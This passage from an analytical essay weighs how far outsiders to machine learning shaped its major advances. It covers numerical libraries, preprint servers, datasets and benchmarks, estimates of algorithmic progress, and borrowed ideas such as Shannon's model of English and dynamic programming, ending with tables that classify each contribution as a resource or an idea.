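Some details of the 1970s design have survived. For ordinary 32-bit numbers, the cuBLAS routine is called cublasSgemm, where the S stands for single precision, as it does in SDOT. The routine also reads tables column by column, because Fortran stored them that way. PyTorch normally stores them row by row, so it passes the two tables in reverse order. This works because (AB)ᵀ = BᵀAᵀ, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns.

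Python is slow, but this rarely matters when the computation runs on a GPU. PyTorch queues each operation, and Python continues to the next line without waiting for the result. The GPU usually takes longer to multiply two large matrices than Python takes to queue the multiplication, so the GPU generally has work waiting.

Image networks needed more adaptation, because BLAS has no routine for sliding a filter over a picture. Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues (2014) complained in *cuDNN* that each research group had to write its own fast code for this and rewrite it for every new chip. They built a library modelled on BLAS. The team came from Nvidia, the Chinese technology company Baidu and the University of California, Berkeley.

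cuDNN again turns filtering into matrix multiplication. In a small example, two filters with 12 weights each form a 2 × 12 table. The image patches under the filter form a 12 × 4 table, with one column for each of four positions. Multiplying the two tables gives all the outputs at once. But the patches overlap, so the second table repeats some numbers up to four times, and GPU memory is scarce. cuDNN therefore builds this table piece by piece inside the chip, without ever storing it whole. Using cuDNN made Caffe, a popular library for image networks, 36% faster on a standard model.

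### MATLAB, Lua Torch and other substitutes

A tool is convenient, but not decisive, if researchers could have used a rival, or written a replacement, with little delay.

By this test, the Python tools were convenient. Many machine learning researchers already used MATLAB, and Chetlur and colleagues explained some of cuDNN's settings by giving their MATLAB names. Torch, an older library used through the Lua language, was another alternative. It had arrays, neural network layers and GPU support before PyTorch existed. According to Paszke and colleagues, most deep learning libraries have converged on Python only since 2014. AlexNet had already won its contest by then.

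Python had advantages over MATLAB, which cost money and was closed to outside changes, and over Lua, which had far fewer libraries for preparing data, doing statistics and drawing graphs. Without NumPy, researchers would probably have stayed with Lua or built up another free language, and newcomers would have had more to learn.

BLAS is a harder case, because neural networks need fast matrix multiplication. But physicists and engineers wanted it too, so chip makers had good reason to supply it even without BLAS. cuDNN also suggests that insiders could have managed without BLAS. Within two years of AlexNet, insiders and Nvidia had produced a standard library for an operation that BLAS lacked, although having BLAS to copy must have helped. If losing BLAS had made every program three times slower, faster machines would have made up the loss in about three years, assuming computing speed doubled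 every two years. Researchers would surely have written faster code sooner than that.

This test may undervalue tools that save many people a little time. If shared software saves each of 10,000 researchers one month a year, the field gains more than 800 person-years of work annually, even if no single advance depends on the software.

### arXiv and conference proceedings

Physicists used to mail one another paper copies of unpublished articles, called preprints, and people at well-known institutions tended to see them first. Paul Ginsparg of Los Alamos National Laboratory wanted to reduce this unfairness. He recalls in *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017) that he spent a couple of afternoons in August 1991 writing a program that let a small group of physicists share drafts by automated email. He expected about 100 articles a year.

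Before the archive existed, some physicists already used a mailing list and fetched the papers they wanted from a remote computer. *Automating the Horae* (2016) reports that the original plan was to store only the latest preprints for a while, but disks had become cheap enough to keep them all. A Stanford Linear Accelerator Center database that had listed physics preprints since 1969 began to include the archive's reference numbers. According to *It was twenty years ago today* (2011), Ginsparg thinks this probably helped physicists accept the archive.

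Machine learning researchers could already publish their work in conference proceedings. The AlexNet paper, which reported one of the field's best-known results, appeared in proceedings in December 2012 and spread without being posted on arXiv.

Conferences publish papers more slowly than arXiv. Suppose there is a deadline every four months and papers appear six months after it. A paper finished at a random time would then wait eight months on average. If five papers each build on the one before, the waits add up to more than three years. arXiv saves less time than this, because researchers could also email drafts or put them on their own websites. Machine learning researchers could also have set up their own archive, since the first version of arXiv took Ginsparg so little time. arXiv was convenient and has probably sped up the field, but it wasn't decisive.

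### Whether software steers research

Software that has substitutes can still affect what researchers try. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 language-processing researchers for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023). Several remembered writing their code from scratch for each project or using their own group's software. One had spent about 90% of the time reprogramming methods from other people's papers. Shared libraries such as PyTorch changed this, and new students could get started in a few weeks instead of six months.

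The interviewees also thought these libraries influenced their choice of methods. One said that "things that software makes easy, people are going to do". Gururaja and colleagues compare such software to funding, because it reduces the work needed for projects that suit it. Other projects take relatively more work, since the researchers have to build their own tools and still compete with groups that did not have to.

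Python had a similar effect. Many mid-career interviewees disliked it, and one called it "a horrible language". But even its strongest critics used it for most of their research, because other programming languages lacked good tools for language processing.

These are researchers' impressions, and nearly all the interviewees had succeeded in the field and worked at Western institutions. The interviews would miss people who left because their ideas did not suit the software. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because programmers write libraries for methods that already work well. *Flashlight* (2022) similarly argues that researchers may dismiss alternatives to deep learning because existing libraries run them badly, but it was written to introduce a rival library.

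The interviews are better evidence for the importance of software in general than for the importance of outsiders' software, because insiders made PyTorch and most of the other libraries that the interviewees mentioned. Outsiders influenced machine learning mainly through Python, which researchers now find difficult to leave.

### Why histories seldom mention these tools

SciPy is harder to credit in a history than AlexNet, which had three makers and won a contest in 2012. SciPy has had more than 600 contributors and spread gradually over more than a decade. A historian who asks what AlexNet needed also has good reason to leave out a tool that had substitutes.

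Citations are little help in finding such tools. A researcher who multiplies matrices with torch.mm may cite PyTorch but has no reason to cite BLAS, and may not know that the program uses it. The 1990 paper that added matrix multiplication to BLAS has 1,224 citations in Scopus, a database of research papers. By comparison, 46.7% of the papers added in 2021 to the main archive of language-processing research cited BERT, a language model from Google.

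Academics have long received little reward for writing software. Lawson recalled that the computer scientist John Rice thought it wrong for professors to get credit for papers but none for programs. Partly to change this, Rice helped found a journal for mathematical software, and the journal published BLAS in 1979. Jack Dongarra, who helped write the original BLAS routines and led much of the later work, won the 2021 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. NumPy's developers waited more than ten years for their first grants, and in 2020 the project still depended heavily on students and researchers working in their free time.

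## What timing comparisons, experiments and citation studies show

Alexander Wissner-Gross, an American scientist and entrepreneur, argues that a lack of data, rather than a lack of new methods, usually delays breakthroughs in AI. As evidence, he compares how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time of each of six well-known advances in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*.

### Six advances and their datasets

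| Advance | Algorithm | Age in years | Dataset | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition (1994) | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken Wall Street Journal articles and other texts | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess (1997) | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation (2005) | Statistical translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text | 0 |
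| Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy! (2011) | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and similar sources | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies objects (2014) | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet competition pictures | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays 29 Atari games (2015) | Q-learning | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment | 2 |
| Average | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

On average, the algorithms were nearly seven times as old as the datasets. Wissner-Gross rounds the averages to 18 and 3 years, which makes the ratio six. He suggests that good algorithms often sit in old papers until somebody gathers the right data.

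Some entries are doubtful. In 1994, speech recognition programs still made many more mistakes than people do in recognizing ordinary conversation. Deep Blue won mainly by examining about 200 million positions a second on custom chips, and the grandmaster games only helped it with openings. Google's translation system developed from the method IBM tried on the Canadian parliament's Hansard, so that algorithm had a dataset from the start. Google added far more text and the computers to process it.

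Most advances combine old and new methods, so the age of the algorithm behind an advance depends on which method an author chooses. Wissner-Gross traces GoogLeNet to the convolutional networks of 1989, but GoogLeNet also built on AlexNet, which was two years old. He traces the Atari program to Q-learning, a method of learning from rewards, but DeepMind first combined Q-learning with a deep network in 2013. If these two algorithms count as two years old, the average age falls from 18.2 years to 10.8. This weakens the pattern, but 10.8 years is still four times the average for the datasets.

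The datasets may also be recent because researchers often gather data for a task once they think they can solve it, as Google did in the same year as its result. Such a dataset will be recent whether or not a lack of data was the obstacle. A lack of computing power also held back some of the algorithms, which the comparison leaves out. Convolutional networks, for example, needed fast chips as well as ImageNet.

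Wissner-Gross included only successes, and most datasets lead to no comparable advance. Communications of the ACM's *Competition Makes Big Datasets the Winners* describes a study of five years of papers on Papers With Code, a website that collected machine learning papers with their software and data. Eight datasets each appeared more than 500 times, while most appeared in fewer than ten papers. A better test would take all the new datasets and algorithms from a given period and count how often an advance followed each kind.

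Even if Wissner-Gross is right about data, his list is not evidence that outsiders contributed more than insiders, because insiders produced most of the datasets on it. Speech researchers recorded the newspaper articles, Fei-Fei Li's team built ImageNet, and machine learning researchers at the University of Alberta built the Arcade Learning Environment, which lets a program play old video games. Google's engineers collected the translation text. Only Watson's documents came largely ready-made from outsiders, mainly the volunteers of Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg.

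Outsiders did supply raw material for all six. Journalists wrote the articles, grandmasters played the chess games, and game companies made the Atari games. But much of this material was as old as the algorithms. Most of the Atari games were about thirty years old by 2015, and George Miller's group had started WordNet 29 years before GoogLeNet. The low ages in the dataset column therefore mostly show how recently insiders had adapted older material.

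### Experiments that change only the data

A researcher can separate the effects of data and method by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft did this in 2001 with a simple language task, in which a program used context to choose between commonly confused words such as "principal" and "principle". Edited text nearly always contains the right word, so nobody had to label the data.

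Earlier work on the task had used about a million words of training text or less. Banko and Brill went up to a billion and tested four learning methods. Accuracy rose from roughly 80% to roughly 95%, and all four methods were still improving at the largest size. The curves were close to straight lines when plotted against the logarithm of the amount of text:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of words)

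Each tenfold increase in text added around five percentage points, so the next five would have taken ten billion words. Banko and Brill suggested that researchers reconsider how much they spent on algorithms compared with text.

In 2017 Chen Sun and colleagues at Google and Carnegie Mellon University ran a similar test on images. They used a Google collection of 300 million images, about 250 times the size of the ImageNet competition's training set. Software had assigned the labels, and about a fifth of them were wrong. A standard network trained only on ImageNet named the right category first for 77.5% of test images, compared with 79.2% when it trained on Google's collection before ImageNet. Results on other vision tasks also rose with the logarithm of the number of training images, and larger networks gained more from the extra data.

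That is a small gain for 250 times as many pictures. Keeping the data fixed and changing the method can give larger gains. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt Yann LeCun's 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. He kept the network the same size but trained it with modern techniques, and its error rate fell by 60%. Another study found that by 2019, researchers could match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet with 1/44 of the computing.

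Experiments like these are the best evidence on how much a given resource helps a given method, but the answer depends on what the method already has. A method with very little data gains a lot from more data, while one that already has a million pictures may gain more from a better design. The results also don't depend on who supplied the data. Writers outside the field produced most of Banko and Brill's text, while Google assembled the 300 million pictures itself.

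### CIFAR-10 and its citations

CIFAR-10, a small dataset of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes, may have helped to make AlexNet possible, although large datasets get most of the attention. Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez (2025) studied its influence in *How small is big enough?*, using interviews, a survey and an analysis of citations.

The seven interviewees included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two leaders of the neural network revival. Their group had done well on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but had no dataset of similar size with natural pictures until CIFAR-10. It was much harder than MNIST but had about as many pictures, so researchers could use similar networks and try new designs quickly. Bengio said they had used it to find tricks for training deeper networks, which Alex Krizhevsky then applied to ImageNet. Rob Fergus, who helped make Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10's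 pictures, doubted that AlexNet would have happened without CIFAR-10.

This evidence consists of judgements by experts close to the events about what would have happened otherwise. Five of the seven interviewees had links to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), for which the dataset is named. Souza and colleagues could not interview the dataset's three creators, Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton.

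The survey went to researchers whose papers had mentioned the CIFAR datasets, and 295 replied, a response rate of a little over 9%. Of these, 76% called CIFAR-10 very or extremely important for deep learning. About 90% rated its availability and the ability to compare results with other people's as very or extremely important reasons for choosing it. Nearly two-thirds had first encountered it as students, and most of the academics now used it in their own teaching. People who had used the dataset were bound to think better of it than people who had not, but the answers about teaching suggest that datasets can spread through teaching, which a list of breakthroughs would miss.

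The citation analysis covers 28,393 papers from 2010 to 2022 that named at least one of 252 labelled datasets in their title, abstract or keywords. The model compares papers that named CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with papers that named other datasets, adjusting for the year, the field, the number of authors and references, the share of authors from companies, and several other differences. A coefficient b means that a paper received 100 × (e^b − 1)% more citations than a similar paper that named other datasets, so a coefficient of 0.701 means 102% more.

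| Dataset named | Citations in patents, 2010–2014 | Citations in patents, 2015–2022 | Citations in papers, 2010–2014 | Citations in papers, 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | +197% | (+47%) | +102% | (+9%) |
| CIFAR-10 with other datasets | (+157%) | (+1%) | +295% | (−19%) |
| ImageNet | +161% | (+7%) | +81% | +47% |

The columns give the years the papers appeared. Brackets mark estimates that do not show a statistically significant difference at the 5% level.

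Papers that used ImageNet or CIFAR-10 were cited much more than others in the early years. After 2014, ImageNet papers kept their advantage in scientific citations, but CIFAR-10 papers did not. By then the best programs made fewer mistakes on CIFAR-10 than people did, so it was no longer a hard test. Souza and colleagues conclude that CIFAR-10 stayed ahead of ImageNet in patent citations in recent years. Their estimates are 47% for CIFAR-10 and 7% for ImageNet, but the margins of error are wide enough that the true figures could be equal. The difference is also small in absolute terms, because there was on average only one patent citation for every six papers.

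None of this shows that CIFAR-10 caused the extra citations. Strong groups may have adopted it early, and their papers would have attracted attention with any dataset. Souza and colleagues call their study primarily descriptive and note that they cannot see which datasets researchers used while developing a method. AlexNet is an example of this problem, if Bengio is right that its developers used CIFAR-10 to prepare for it.

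The analysis also leaves out 23 papers with exceptionally high citation counts, because a few extreme values could distort the averages. One of them introduced ResNet, a widely used design for image networks, and had more than 95,000 citations. Leaving these papers out is statistically sensible, but it limits the results to ordinary papers, and the argument about decisive contributions is about exceptional ones.

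CIFAR-10 is weak evidence for outside contributions because insiders made it. Graduate students supervised by Hinton labelled the pictures at a summer school in August 2008. CIFAR, the institute that ran the summer school, is a better candidate for an outside contributor. It funds research in many fields and began supporting Hinton's group in 2004, when neural networks were out of favour. It gave modest sums for meetings and summer schools where members could discuss work that drew little interest in their own departments. Papers rarely cite a summer school, so a citation study cannot measure how much this helped. CIFAR also helped pay for the study, and Aldo Geuna is a CIFAR fellow.

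### How DARPA made benchmarks normal

CIFAR-10 was useful partly because researchers were already used to comparing scores on the same data. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace this habit largely to DARPA. They interviewed 45 people, including officials from DARPA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) who had introduced formal testing to the field.

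From the 1960s DARPA had given large grants to a few AI laboratories with almost no conditions. Its programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the results. According to a history DARPA commissioned, they judged the work partly by how nervous and sweaty the speakers were at meetings. By the mid-1980s the laboratories had broken many promises, and DARPA had only a small budget for speech recognition.

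In 1985 a programme manager, Allen Sears, proposed a competition in which teams would build programs to transcribe speech. DARPA would run the programs on recordings the teams had never had access to, and the one that got the most words right would win the grant. Every team had to share its methods. His colleague Charles Wayne, who had come from the National Security Agency, organised the first contest in 1987. Carnegie Mellon University entered a program based on hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method from the 1960s that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". BBN won narrowly. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical method won easily.

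Some researchers disliked being tested, but many soon began testing their own programs far more often than DARPA required. The practice spread to translation, text search and computer vision, and conferences began to run contests without government help. MNIST, which became one of the most widely used benchmarks, was an improved version of a NIST dataset.

This is a stronger case for outsiders than any of Wissner-Gross's six datasets. Sears and Wayne were officials who wanted to know what the government was getting for its money. They gave the field an institution in which different methods could compete, but did not specify how a machine should learn.

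But insiders had much the same idea earlier. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, point out that Bill Highleyman described many of the principles in 1959 in his doctoral thesis on reading handwritten characters and mailed his data to other researchers. David Aha's online collection of datasets appeared around the same time as DARPA's contests. Benchmarks would therefore probably have spread without DARPA, but more slowly, because a student could share data but could not make grants depend on the results.

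It is hard to say how much the delay would have mattered. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning. He says neural networks carried a stigma, and people changed their minds only after a striking result on a test that everyone understood. On this view, benchmarks mattered for persuasion as well as for training.

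Too many researchers may also have been persuaded to work on neural networks. Koch and Peterson counted papers on different methods among 90,000 from 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018. The number on neural networks rose sharply from 2013, while the numbers on rivals such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks stayed roughly level. Because the field was growing fast, the rivals' share fell steeply. They blame this partly on benchmarks. If researchers need the best score to get published, the safest plan is to make a small change to the method that already scores best.

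The way papers reported results also changed. Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples and so shows which methods do well with few examples. Later papers mostly gave a table of final scores on a fixed dataset, which does not show that advantage. Benchmarks can therefore favour one kind of method over another.

The publication counts also fit a simpler explanation, that researchers moved to neural networks because they worked better. Koch and Peterson themselves say that rival methods could not make the same use of large datasets and parallel chips. To show that benchmarks held back a better idea, someone would have to find the idea and make it work.

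Benchmark scores also have limits as evidence. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a score on a test set is a good guide to performance on new examples if the test examples are independent of the model, are drawn at random from the same source as the new ones, and are numerous enough to average out luck. Even then, the score applies only to examples from that source. A claim that image recognition in general has improved needs further evidence, such as similar gains on other collections of pictures.

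### Computing power and better methods

Several studies have tried to divide the progress of language models between computing power and methods. Ho and colleagues used results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from a formula for a model's prediction error L:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, and the other letters are constants. A bigger model reduces the second term, and more text reduces the third. Ho and colleagues then added the year of publication, so that a parameter or token could count for more in a later model than in an earlier one. Their preferred version left out E, which they could not estimate well. They found that the computing power needed to reach a given result halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14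 months.

At that rate, better methods from 2014 to 2023 had the same effect as using about 22,000 times as much computing. The computing used grew about a million-fold. These factors multiply, so their logarithms, 4.3 and 6.0, can be added to compare their shares. Growth in computing therefore accounts for 6.0 ÷ 10.3, or 58%, of the combined gain.

Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values, a way of sharing credit when causes interact. Suppose that more computing alone would cut an error score from 10 to 6, better methods alone would cut it to 8, and both together would cut it to 3. Computing removes 4 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, for an average of 4.5. Methods remove 2 or 3, for an average of 2.5. Computing therefore gets 64% of the credit. When the researchers applied this calculation to real pairs of models, larger models and more text got 60 to 95% of the credit,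 and better methods got 5 to 40%. Of the improvement between a 2012 network and GPT-3, for example, they credited 49% to more parameters, 32% to more text and 19% to better methods.

Publication year is a crude measure of better methods because it also reflects everything else that improved over time. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish the effect of cleaner text from that of methods that make better use of text. They also assumed that all laboratories were equally advanced at any given time. Epoch AI's later post, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, accepts a criticism that this assumption could have made the estimated rate up to nine times too high.

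*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates with halving times of six to eight months. It argues that they cannot confirm each other, because two concern the cost of training a model and the third concerns the cost of running one.

Gundlach and colleagues instead tested improvements directly, on small models. Projected to the largest training runs of 2023, their results give a total gain of about 3,360-fold, less than a sixth of the 22,000-fold estimate. The total has three parts:

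- the change from LSTMs to early Transformers: 352-fold
- a better balance between model size and text: 3.7-fold
- everything else: 2.6-fold

The second item corrected a mistake by OpenAI's researchers, who in 2020 had advised spending most of any extra computing on larger models. With 100 times as much computing, their rule implied about 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as much text. DeepMind found in 2022 that parameters and text should grow equally, about tenfold each. Insiders made both changes, which together account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

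The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that an earlier version of the study extended the measured trend about 100,000-fold. For small training runs, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods brought perhaps a 20-fold gain over the decade, less than the 32-fold gain chips would make by doubling in speed every two years.

They did not test changes in data, which may explain part of the remaining gap. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of what people credit to algorithms comes from better training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training small models with combinations of seven public recipes for building a model and seven public text collections, from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions.

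Changing from the oldest text to the newest was equivalent to using 12 times as much computing, and changing from the oldest recipe to the newest was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. If the two gains were independent, together they would come to about 44 times. Patel and Han report a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year for six years, or only about 15 times, so the two overlap a good deal. Similarly, the separate gains that Gundlach and colleagues found multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the improvements gave only a 7.9-fold gain when used together.

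The comparison may also understate the value of methods. Patel and Han point out that many design improvements keep very large training runs from failing, which has no value in a small experiment. Small models may also benefit more from carefully chosen text, because they have less capacity for useless material. All these studies cover only pretraining, while much of the progress of the past two years has come from later stages of training.

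Even where data or computing power accounts for a large share of progress, that share cannot all be credited to outsiders. Nvidia was designing its chips with neural networks in mind for much of the period. The text collections are a clearer case, because most of them are selections from the same archive, Common Crawl. The oldest, from 2019, contained only pages that Reddit users had linked to, about 9 billion tokens. The newest drew on the whole archive and used a classifier to find the pages most likely to improve a model. Outsiders wrote and collected the pages in both cases, so most of the 12-fold gain came from insiders learning to select better ones.

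## Outsiders' ideas set against outsiders' resources

Language models learn by predicting the next token of a text, and outsiders supplied both the text and the prediction task. Around 1950 Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Laboratories, the telephone company's research arm, had people do the same task by guessing what came next in a text. Testing whether resources outnumber ideas among outsiders' decisive contributions requires counting ideas like his alongside the chips, archives and records.

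### Language

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, treated English as a random process in which the probability of each letter or word depends on the ones before it. He wanted to know how far engineers could compress a message by using these patterns. Three years later Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, measured how uncertain the next letter is:

F = −Σ p(b, j) × log₂ p(j | b)

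Here b is a block of letters, j is the letter after it, and the sum runs over every combination. The uncertainty is 4.14 bits for a guesser who knows only how common each letter is. It falls to 3.56 bits if the guesser also knows the previous letter, and to 3.3 with the previous two. Shannon had no tables for longer blocks, so he asked a person to guess a passage one letter at a time. The person got 89 of 129 letters right on the first try. From further tests, Shannon estimated that a reader who knows the previous 100 letters faces about one bit of uncertainty. When developers train a language model, they reduce an error that is the same kind of quantity, calculated for tokens.

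Linguists contributed the principle that words with similar meanings appear in similar surroundings. In *Distributional Structure*, Harris (1954) observed that "oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same sentences, while "lawyer" shares only some of them. He proposed using the difference in surroundings as a rough measure of the difference in meaning. The British linguist J. R. Firth made a similar point in 1957: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Language models now represent each word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar surroundings get similar numbers.

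The linguists' influence is doubtful. Brunila and LaViolette (2022) report in *What company do words keep?* that the 1990s papers that first turned words into lists of numbers generally did not cite Harris or Firth. Such citations became common only after the success of word2vec, a 2013 program that did the same. Firth might not have welcomed the citations, since he was sceptical of mechanising linguistics and thought a word's context included the people and objects around the speaker.

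### Rewards

Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force, studied problems that need a series of decisions, such as stocking a department store. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) he starts from the principle that, whatever the first decision was, the remaining ones must be the best possible from the state it led to. With N decisions left, the best result obtainable from state p is therefore

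f_N(p) = the largest value of f_{N−1}(T_k(p)) over all decisions k

where T_k(p) is the state that decision k leads to. Suppose there are six decisions, with ten options each time. Checking every plan means checking a million. If the system has only 100 possible states, Bellman's method needs 6 × 100 × 10 = 6,000 checks.

The idea reached machine learning partly by luck. Chris Watkins, who worked on AI at the electronics company Philips, recalls in Royal Holloway's *Turing Award 2025* that in 1987 he read a paper by Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson about a program that learned to balance a pole, and wondered why it worked. He found an answer in a 1962 book by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus because the company library was small and a little out of date. The book's method assumed complete knowledge of what each decision would do. Watkins asked how a small animal without that knowledge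 could learn the best actions from experience. This led to Q-learning, which DeepMind later used in its Atari program.

Psychologists had their own rule for learning from rewards. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that an animal changes its expectation V of a reward in proportion to its surprise:

change in V = α × (λ − V)

where λ is the reward it receives and α is the speed of learning. If α is 0.5 and the reward is 1, the expectation rises from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75. Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, found few models in experimental psychology as influential. But Sutton and Barto, in *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning*, point out that the engineers Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff had already described the rule as a way of training networks.

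Psychology contributed more to machine learning through a general observation than through a formula. An animal that has learned that a bell predicts food will treat the bell as a reward. Sutton and Barto built this into temporal-difference learning, in which a program corrects each prediction using the next one, without waiting for the final outcome. Barto confirms this influence in *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, published in Communications of the ACM.

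### Engineering, statistics and physics

Backpropagation is a case of reverse-mode differentiation, which works backwards through a calculation to find how much each input affects the result. One backward pass takes about as much computation as one run of the calculation. Without it, a researcher could change each of AlexNet's 60 million parameters slightly and rerun the network each time, but one training step would then take 60 million runs. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) traces the method to engineers working on control problems, including Henry Kelley in 1960 and Arthur Bryson in 1961. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish mathematician and computer scientist, gave the first efficient general version in his 1970 master's thesis. He wanted to estimate rounding errors, and the thesis did not mention neural networks.

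In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model for experiments such as taste tests, in which judges compare items two at a time. Each item has a score s, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

A lead of one point means judges choose A 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means 88%. AI companies use the same formula to train chatbots. People choose the better of two answers, and a program learns to score answers in a way that predicts those choices. The chatbot is then trained to give answers that score highly.

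Two ideas came from physics. In 1982 John Hopfield described a network whose units behave like the atoms of a magnet. Each unit switches only if the switch lowers the network's total energy, so the network settles into a stored pattern and can restore a damaged picture. Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski developed Hopfield's network into the Boltzmann machine, though today's main systems use neither. In 2015 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who had trained as a physicist, and three colleagues borrowed from the theory of diffusion, which describes how a drop of ink spreads through water. They added noise to data in small steps until only noise remained, and trained a network to undo each step. Such a network can turn pure noise into a new picture, and many image generators now work this way.

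Two ideas from earlier sections belong on the list too: Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, and the biologists' comparison of related proteins that AlphaFold relies on.

### Ten ideas and fifteen resources

"From WordNet to ImageNet" covers WordNet, the photographs that people posted online, and Mechanical Turk, and "Gaming graphics chips and CUDA" covers gaming GPUs and CUDA. "Web text and other records made for other purposes" covers Hansard, web text, Common Crawl, Reddit's votes, the Protein Data Bank and CASP. "Scientific software and preprint servers built outside machine learning" covers BLAS, the scientific Python tools and arXiv, and "What timing comparisons, experiments and citation studies show" covers DARPA's speech contests.

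The table classes each contribution as outside based on its makers' training, their institution at the time, or the purpose of the work. "Yes" in the last column means a major advance would probably have failed or come much later without the contribution.

| Contribution | Makers' field | Type | Outside by | Decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on the web and in books | The public | Resource | All three | Yes |
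| Photographs posted online | The public | Resource | All three | Yes |
| Gaming GPUs | Computer graphics | Resource | All three | Yes |
| Protein Data Bank | Biology | Resource | All three | Yes |
| CUDA | Computer graphics | Resource | All three | Possibly |
| Mechanical Turk | Online retail | Resource | All three | Possibly |
| Hansard | Parliamentary reporting | Resource | All three | Possibly |
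| DARPA's speech contests | Defence administration | Resource | Training, institution | Possibly |
| WordNet | Psychology | Resource | All three | No |
| Common Crawl | Internet business | Resource | All three | No |
| Reddit's votes | The public | Resource | All three | No |
| CASP | Biology | Resource | All three | No |
| BLAS | Numerical computing | Resource | All three | No |
| Scientific Python tools | Several sciences | Resource | All three | No |
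| arXiv | Physics | Resource | All three | No |
| Statistical model of English | Communications engineering | Idea | All three | Possibly |
| Dynamic programming | Mathematics | Idea | All three | Possibly |
| Comparison of related proteins | Biology | Idea | All three | Possibly |
| Reverse-mode differentiation | Control engineering, mathematics | Idea | All three | No |
| Meaning from surroundings | Linguistics | Idea | All three | No |
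| Rescorla-Wagner rule | Psychology | Idea | All three | No |
| Bradley-Terry model | Statistics | Idea | All three | No |
| Hopfield's network | Physics | Idea | Training, institution | No |
| Perceptron | Psychology | Idea | Training, institution | No |
| Diffusion models | Physics | Idea | Training | No |

None of these ideas clearly depended on the outsider who contributed it, because most had a substitute. Machine learning needed reverse-mode differentiation but could have got it without Linnainmaa, since David Rumelhart and Yann LeCun each worked out backpropagation again in the 1980s. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley-Terry formula in 1929, before Bradley and Terry did, as a way to rank chess players. In 2019 two computer scientists, Yang Song and Stefano Ermon, reached a method very close to diffusion models from a different starting point.

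The three ideas marked "possibly" are harder to judge. The mathematician Andrei Markov had studied sequences of letters in 1913, so somebody else might have proposed Shannon's model. Other mathematicians and economists were working on series of decisions by 1949, and they had decades to complete the theory before Watkins needed it. AlphaFold's network might have learned by itself that certain parts of related proteins change together, but its designers already knew to look for this pattern.

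The share of resources under each coding rule is:

| Outsider judged by | All entries | "Yes" or "possibly" | "Yes" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 15 of 25 (60%) | 8 of 11 (73%) | 4 of 4 |
| Institution | 15 of 24 (63%) | 8 of 11 (73%) | 4 of 4 |
| Purpose | 14 of 21 (67%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 4 of 4 |

Judging by purpose instead barely changes the result. It removes three ideas, none of them decisive. Six of the other seven came from people who were not trying to make a machine learn, and the biologists were trying to understand proteins.

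The column for all entries means little, because the two lists aren't random samples. A longer search would have added entries to both, such as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's 1962 description of cells in the visual cortex, which inspired the design of image networks. The counts also depend a little on how the entries are divided. If the photographs and text count as one resource, and CUDA counts as part of the GPUs, then 6 of 9 resources are in the middle column under the training rule.

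The result depends much more on the meaning of "decisive". A looser test would count a contribution as decisive if an advance needed something of its kind, whoever supplied it. Five ideas would pass: predicting the next symbol, dynamic programming, reverse-mode differentiation, the Perceptron's trainable neuron and the comparison of proteins. Nine resources would also pass, including some web crawl and some fast routine for multiplying matrices, so resources would make up 9 of the 14 decisive contributions, or 64%. Applying the looser test to ideas but the strict one to resources would reduce that to 4 of 9, a minority. Histories that credit Linnainmaa with backpropagation but call WordNet replaceable make this mistake.

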